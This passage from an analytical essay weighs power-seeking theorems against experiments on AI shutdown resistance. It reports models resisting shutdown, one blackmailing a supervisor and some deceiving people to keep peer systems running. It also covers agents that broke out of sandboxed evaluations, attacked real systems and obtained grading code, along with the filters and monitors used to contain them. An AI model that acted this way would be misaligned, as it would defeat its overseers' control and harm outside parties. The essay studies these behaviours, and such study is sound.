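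The proof works by swapping rewards. If "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the pond's makes the garden best. Swapping it with the shed's or the gate's does the same, so every case in which shutdown is best has three counterparts in which the garden is best. "Most reward functions" therefore means most ways of shuffling one function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 for being off and 0.75 for the best of three places in the garden.

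The result depends on the robot being patient. A robot that cares only about its next step compares being off with being on the first patch of grass outside the door, and each ranks higher equally often across the shuffles.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are more complicated than their model and that trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the result to many agents that don't choose optimally. A more serious limitation is that nobody picks a reward function by shuffling. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good one, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

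### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the argument to agents whose goals come from training. Training rules out many goals but rarely leaves just one. An example is the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the training equally well.

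Suppose the gardening robot was trained only indoors and now faces the choice at the back door for the first time. Its goal assigns values to the pond and to being off, but those values never affected what it did indoors. We can therefore swap them and get another goal that fits the training just as well.

Say the original goal gives 5 points for shutting down, which can happen only once, and 2 points for each hour at the pond. Each hour counts half as much as the one before, so staying at the pond is worth

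2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 4.

The robot shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 2 and staying at the pond is worth 5 × 2 = 10, so the robot stays on. The swap always changes shutting down to staying on, as long as returning to a place repeatedly is worth more than visiting it once. If there are n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three places, this is again three quarters.

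Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, is fairly patient, and cannot get from the new situation back to any situation it met in training. They also assume that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. They ask for research into how realistic these assumptions are.

Thorstad disputes this last assumption. He asks you to imagine coming across an unattended albino snake, a situation you have never been in. You could steal the snake, kill it, or use it to frighten children, but you will probably walk away, because you have learned not to steal other things. Modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. A robot that has learned to stop on command in the kitchen will probably stop in the garden too.

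This seems right, and CoinRun supports it. The agent reliably ran to the end of the level, a simple goal closely related to the right one, rather than picking at random from all the goals that fitted its training. So training can produce the wrong goal, but we can't tell how often it will by counting the possible goals. Thorstad agrees that developers may be giving systems too little practice with shutdown requests, and that adding more of this practice to training could make the systems safer.

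### What counts as one outcome

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) used the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace the single state "off" with Dreamland, a place the gardening robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If it could settle into any of ten ways of counting sheep, there would be thirteen final states, and the best would be in Dreamland in ten out of thirteen shuffles. By the same reasoning as before, most goals would now lead the robot to give up the garden.

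One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all ten ways of counting sheep are much the same. But that reply depends on how the agent actually values things, so we can no longer predict its choice just by counting states. Alternatively, one could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. The Dreamland example is a strong objection to drawing probabilities from the theorems. It resembles Ngo's point that the axioms don't specify which details make two situations different.

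Thorstad's objection that an agent may have other goals that conflict with seeking power applies here too. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He accepts that power is useful for many goals and that agents may sometimes pursue it, but he disputes the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thornley's first shutdown theorem doesn't rely on counting, but it applies only once we know that the agent prefers to keep running.

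### Random desires and weak biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and lets chance decide how much she wants each complete way the world could turn out. In any single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. If all we know is that she can accept shutdown or resist it, we should give each a 50% chance.

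He does find three biases when there are more options or later choices. The first is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results tends to have a middling expected utility, so it is less often the best one. Suppose two options have guaranteed results, a third is a coin toss between two other results, and Sia's desires follow a bell curve. She picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

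The second bias is towards keeping her current desires, which fits MIRI's argument about the murder pill. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this bias, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. At the back door, Sia has one plan that ends with her shut down and three that end in the garden. If all four are equally predictable, she shuts down 25% of the time, as in Turner and colleagues' count. But power-seeking plans also tend to be less predictable, so the first bias counts against them. If each garden plan had two equally likely results, she would shut down about 30% of the time. Gallow doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a realistic decision.

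He concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. He also notes that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. For example, being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work.

### When power is worth the risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that offers more.

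This covers survival fairly well. An agent that stays on can usually get roughly the same result as being off by doing nothing, and it has other options too. If staying on has no downside, an agent that cares only about results has no reason to shut down. Tarsney notes that this involves some idealisation. The idealisation matters when the agent has been asked to shut down, because staying on is disobedient even if the agent then does nothing.

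Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we then can't always say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the best it can do is:

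| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes, one bad) | **1** | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, three bad) | 1/3 | **1/2** |

The first agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, and the second wants the power to bring about the one thing it likes. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

The prediction is stronger if an agent has a chance of almost absolute power, because such power is useful whatever the agent wants. Even then, the bid may not be worth the risk. Let u be the value of the agent's current prospects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a bid for absolute power succeeds with probability p, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. Then the agent makes the bid only if p > u. Soares's broom, whose cauldron is already 99.9% likely to be full, would make a bid only if it was more than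 99.9% likely to succeed. A bounded goal can therefore discourage risky bids for power, but not safe ones.

Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reply to anyone who is reassured that Gallow's biases are weak, but it works only if the agent's goals are close to random. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that they might dislike power or have values close to ours.

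In all of these arguments, coherence makes an agent pursue its goals effectively, but whether it resists shutdown depends on what those goals are. An agent with Harms's goal of being corrigible would be just as coherent in helping people switch it off. So to predict how an AI system will respond to shutdown, we need evidence about what its training has taught it to value.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

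*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked on a set of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and kept answering.

According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had not been told to allow it. An instruction to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that it should comply even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% with the strongest wording, which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any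 other instruction" and also appears in an earlier report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising. It suggests that the models weren't simply obeying whoever had the most authority.

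Thorstad doesn't dispute that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to inferring that they would do so when the result would be catastrophic, since nothing in the test was harmful and the resistance that remained after the instruction came largely from one model. The high rates before the instruction are also easy to understand, because someone had asked the models to solve the problems and nobody had told them that stopping was more important.

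### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined a similar test more closely. They started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard. They counted anything other than going straight to the shutdown as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first, so their rates can't be compared with those of Schlatter and colleagues.

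| What the model was told | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing about allowing shutdown, but the message comes after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

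OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply after the simple warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. They accept that the models might still have a mild preference for survival, and that seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule it out. They also tried Palisade Research's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own. They think the original behaviour points to a risk of accidents, because no user can foresee every conflict between instructions.

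A commenter on the post thought the researchers had missed the point. The commenter argued that if a model avoids shutdown because it has problems left to solve, it is already reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts. In the commenter's view, a model that obeys a clear order shows only that it cares more about obeying for now, and nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself. The commenter saw no such difference, because a model only has to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

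The commenter is right about the theory. Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't need to value its own existence to resist shutdown, so the lack of a survival drive in these tests isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. But the researchers are right that the tests give little evidence of what a model would do without a conflicting task. The tests also show that a model can pursue a task and still give way to an order, as we would expect from Thorstad's point about multiple goals.

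### Newer models and real requests

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tested seven newer models on recordings of coding work, using a total of 63,000 requests to stop. The models could check each request's digital signature. Overall, they failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of software bugs, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of tasks done by typing commands), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work.

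The researchers also ran tests without signatures, and others in which they hid a fake request in a file that the model read during its task. In the fake cases, stopping was the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signatures | Failed to stop, without signatures | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
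| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop when they had no signatures, but it always stopped when they did. It also ignored almost every fake request, so much of its resistance was probably caution about who was asking rather than a wish to keep running. The signature system also came with instructions about how to stop, which may have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very compliant by comparison, but it would stop for almost anyone.

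Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In about 61% of the failures in the recordings of real work, the model had already checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Models that gave a reason often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In some failures, a model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the option for postponing.

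In all three settings, models were most likely to stop when the request said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. We would expect this if models carry on mainly because their work is unfinished. But in the recordings of real work, they were almost as likely to stop for a human overseer.

### Survival, the task or confusion

These results suggest attachment to the task and confusion more than a stable preference for survival. Models stopped resisting when the work was finished, and the threat of being wiped and replaced made no difference.

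Other experiments fit this pattern less well. In a 2025 test by Anthropic that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports a 2026 study by researchers at two Californian universities, in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to keep other AI systems running. Nobody had told the models to do this, and a preference for their own survival wouldn't explain it. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may be copying the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If they are copying people, a model could also defend itself because characters in its training text do, without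 having a settled aim of surviving.

Telling a model to comply can't separate these explanations. An obedient model will give way whether it wants to survive, wants to finish its work, or didn't understand what to do. A better experiment would leave out the order and vary the reasons for resisting one at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Change to the test | If it wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | If it is confused |
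|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the work equally well | No change | Less resistance | No change |
| Shutdown is permanent instead of a short pause | More resistance | No change if the work is safe | No change |
| The message explains exactly what will happen and who sent it | No change | No change | Less resistance |

The most useful test would be one where shutdown doesn't threaten the model's work, the message clearly says the shutdown is permanent, and the model can easily avoid it without disobeying an order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda came close, but when they threatened to wipe the model, they also clearly ordered it to comply, and when they removed the conflict with the task, they didn't threaten to wipe it. If a model resisted in this test, researchers could gradually increase what it had to give up to avoid shutdown and see when it stopped resisting. They would also need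 to repeat the test with different wordings and kinds of work. Resistance should persist through these changes if it comes from a stable preference, but if the model is imitating human behaviour, its resistance would probably depend more on how closely the scene resembled a story.

Even this experiment might not test what the theorems are about. A model that suspects a test may behave well, and the goals that matter most may come from training rather than from its instructions. *ShutdownMod* suggests testing models deliberately given bad goals, as well as models told to choose their own. It also suggests giving agents a way to influence whether anyone asks them to stop, because an agent that talked its operator out of making the request would count as perfectly compliant in the current tests.

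## Have AI systems done hard bounded tasks without exceeding their limits?

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought mathematics was the most likely field in which a powerful AI system could do hard work safely. They disagreed about most other work. Yudkowsky expected capable systems to treat restrictions as obstacles, while Ngo expected their habits to depend on what training had rewarded. By the end of 2026, AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. That year, AI agents also broke into real organisations' computers during tests that their developers had meant to seal off.

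### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later.

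Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof. The communities also compared the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, in case the code proved something else. They ran the checks on an inert copy that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect. Rubinstein separately confirmed both this result and a more general one in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

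People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting Claude, and even before they understand it. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich didn't understand the proof yet, but said the computer was far pickier than he was. Yudkowsky had this kind of checking in mind when he called mathematics safer than science. But such checking covers only the finished proof, not what a system does while looking for it.

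The search took about six weeks, according to the timeline summarised in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a part of number theory where they might work again. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt a few months earlier, when a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude to tackle the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. In the later attempt, a specialist chose the approach and the model may also have been better, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

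Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Bostrom used this task as a warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's story, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to improve its chances. Claude's work required nothing like that, but this is only weak evidence against Bostrom's worry, because Claude couldn't have converted the solar system. A mathematician was also steering, so Claude had less occasion to decide for itself what the work required.

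### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

A better test of agents working alone comes from Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but nobody had turned the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how teams of Anthropic's agents did this twice:

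| | September 2026 | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Direction during the run | A researcher | None, apart from automatic reminders |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work | Ordinary file-sharing and a database |
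| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

Anthropic gave the later team the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 small results from the September proof. It also made one agent the leader and told that agent to divide up the work. Within those limits, the agents decided how to prove each statement and how to organise 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years of combined running time.

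They also worked inside strict boundaries. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. An automatic filter examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed what the agents had done. Martin concludes that teams like this can pursue ambitious goals within carefully designed boundaries. That would help people get useful work from agents they don't fully trust. But we can't tell from this whether the agents would have stayed within the same limits without a filter, since a filter contains agents whether or not they are trying to leave.

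### A general agent with a narrow job

Neither result came from the shallow prover Yudkowsky had in mind when he made his concession about mathematics. Fable 5.2 is a general model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it also designed working electronic devices, solved two problems in black hole physics, and helped engineers move large codebases to new systems. The agents that formalised Fermat's theorem used the same kinds of tools a programmer would use.

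So the narrow prover remains untested. It might have worked, but developers used general models to prove the theorems instead, probably because those models are worth much more to them. They have shown that a general agent can complete a narrow job, which is a weaker result for safety because the agent still has all its other abilities while it does mathematics. A prover that knows nothing about computer networks can't break into one, but Fable 5.2 would have to choose not to or be stopped.

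Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that proving the hypothesis was the example people had most often given in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams takes this possibility seriously but also describes another, in which the skills that solve the hardest mathematical problems don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

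The old disagreement about red and blue cars depends partly on which of them is right. If skill at proofs carries over only to other work with checkable answers, Ngo was right that an AI can be good at some things without being good at others. But this would be less reassuring than it sounds, because the skill might still carry over to hacking, where success is also easy to check.

### How long agents can keep to a task

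Ngo's example of a safe system was a laboratory assistant that would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. The best measurements of how close AI systems are to that limit come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that these systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

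These figures have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest horizon at the start of the year at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That model's successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

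The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. That twelve-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

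Tenfold increases in task length don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI systems perform less impressively in ordinary workplaces. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from METR's results to estimate the length of tasks that models should complete 80% of the time, and compared the estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and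 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Judgement seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

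This uneven picture fits Ngo's general expectation that systems would become good at what their training rewards, since developers can easily reward a correct proof or a working program. But his particular example, a limit of about a week, no longer looks secure. At the current rate of doubling, a horizon of one working week would become a working month in a little over seven months.

The time horizon is still an indirect measure of persistence, and the work on Fermat's theorem shows it more directly. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this by keeping a shared map of which statements depended on which, so that any agent could see what was left to do. In the later run, the agents kept track by claiming tasks and leaving notes in the database. The leader also received 19 automatic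 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

Much of the persistence and orchestration therefore belonged to the team and its records. The project could move forward even if an individual agent forgot things. This confirms the worry that written records can get a system past a limit on its memory. The records also give developers something to inspect, because a plan that a thousand agents share through a database is easier to read than one inside a neural network.

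### Agents that left their tests

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

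According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulations. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

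Its next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covered a wider range of work. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

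### What the agents were after

Anthropic's account of its September cases combines recklessness with a mistake about what was real. The mistake is understandable, since the instructions said that the exercise was a simulation. But a mistake of this kind excuses an agent only if the agent is almost certain. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point, and doing the same thing to a real company is worth −200. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the company is real, going ahead is worth

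(0.98 × 1) − (0.02 × 200) = −3.02.

The agent should stop and ask. With these values, it should go ahead only if it puts the chance that the company is real below about 0.5%. An agent that noticed evidence of a real company and carried on was therefore either extremely overconfident or not much concerned about the harm. These faults can reinforce each other if an agent examines the evidence less carefully when the answer might require it to stop.

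Confusion about whether a website is real explains the October cases less well, because a restriction on the site is a reason to stop either way. Working around the restriction looks more like the behaviour Yudkowsky predicted. But it is also consistent with Ngo's view, if training rewarded the models for finishing tasks and seldom penalised how they did it.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had a different motive, more like that of a student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme but leaves the answers alone. She might use the scheme to do what the teacher wants or to find out what the teacher never checks, but either way she broke in for the sake of her mark. An interest in scores is more general than an interest in any one task, because nearly every evaluation has a score. An agent with that interest would have a reason to gain access to graders wherever it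 worked, so the interest resembles the instrumental goals that Bostrom and Omohundro described.

This may help explain why proofs and security tests turned out so differently. A team formalising a theorem can run Lean itself to see whether a proof passes, so it has nothing to gain by finding out how the grader works. Agents that don't know how their work will be scored have a reason to find out. The comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks, models and safeguards all differed. The security tests asked agents to practise breaking into systems, so the limit they exceeded was on which systems they were allowed to attack.

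Many of these agents were seeking power, whatever their motives, because they tried to gain access beyond their permissions. It is less clear whether they wanted power for anything beyond the test. The agents in Anthropic's cases didn't conceal their actions, which is some evidence that they wanted it only for the test, because an agent with a lasting aim that its developers would oppose has a reason to hide it. But this evidence is weak if the agents believed they were in a simulation where they were supposed to break in.

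These incidents are evidence that a bounded task isn't enough to keep a capable agent within its limits. They don't settle the older argument about coherence. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that systems would get around restrictions, but he expected this to result from deep, general planning. Training could produce the same behaviour by strengthening a habit of finishing tasks.

### Whether small flaws are fatal

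MIRI fears that even slightly wrong motives could lead a sufficiently powerful system to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that training may produce motives quite unlike ours, but denies that this alone makes a system unsafe.

Carlsmith separates two standards for an AI. The first is that we would be happy to see it pursue its values with unlimited power. A small error in those values might then be disastrous, because the AI would be choosing the whole future according to them. The second is that the AI does useful work and doesn't go rogue in the situations it actually encounters. An AI with strange motives can meet this second standard, as long as those motives lead it to reject rogue behaviour in those situations. Similarly, an accountant may have eccentric reasons for never stealing from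 clients, but their money is safe if those reasons hold whenever she could take it.

The incidents show why this standard is attractive and how hard it is to meet. The agents' flaws did limited damage, and people discovered them and tightened the safeguards. That is a better outcome than the single fatal error MIRI describes, though the agents may not have been capable of anything worse. But the agents failed in situations they actually met, so a developer can't assume that such situations will never come up.

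The more agents there are, the harder it is for all of them to stay within their limits. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding its limits during a test, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), though on average only 1.2 would. METR found that about 700 of 1,200 agents took part in going beyond their limits, so the failures were clearly not rare and independent. The agents shared a situation and could communicate, so hundreds could adopt one agent's bad idea.

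MIRI would add that the most important situations are those in which an AI could really take control, and developers can't safely test these in advance. Carlsmith's standard doesn't remove that difficulty, but it does mean developers need to establish whether a system will refuse a particular kind of action when it has the opportunity, rather than whether its values are right in every detail. For this purpose, an agent that once ignored a restriction because it misunderstood a test is less worrying than one that ignores restrictions whenever they lower its score.

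### Evidence that would separate the motives

Investigators could learn more by repeating the tests under controlled conditions, with simulated companies and no outside connections. To find out whether agents cared about their scores, investigators could tell one group of agents exactly how the grading worked and not tell another. If only the second group searched for the grader, the motive METR described would be the likely explanation. If both groups left their sandboxes equally often, something about the task would be a better explanation.

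Testing for confusion is harder, because investigators would have to convince an agent that a simulated company was real. They could vary the strength of the evidence and ask the agent, before it acted, how likely the company was to be real. An agent that said 50% and attacked anyway would be reckless, whereas one that stopped as soon as its estimate rose would mainly have needed better information.

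Researchers could test for a more lasting interest in power by letting agents find access that is useless for their current task. For example, they might put a password for a larger computer in the files of a team of agents proving an easy theorem. A team that cared only about its proof would have no reason to take the password. If the agents took it anyway, recorded it for later runs, or kept using it after finishing the proof, recklessness and score-seeking would no longer explain their behaviour well.

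None of these experiments would show where the motive came from. To find out, developers would have to train similar models with and without rewards for getting around restrictions, then give both sets harder and harder tasks. Ngo's view implies that the models trained without such rewards would mostly stay within their limits, while Yudkowsky's implies that they too would start looking for ways around them once the tasks were hard enough.
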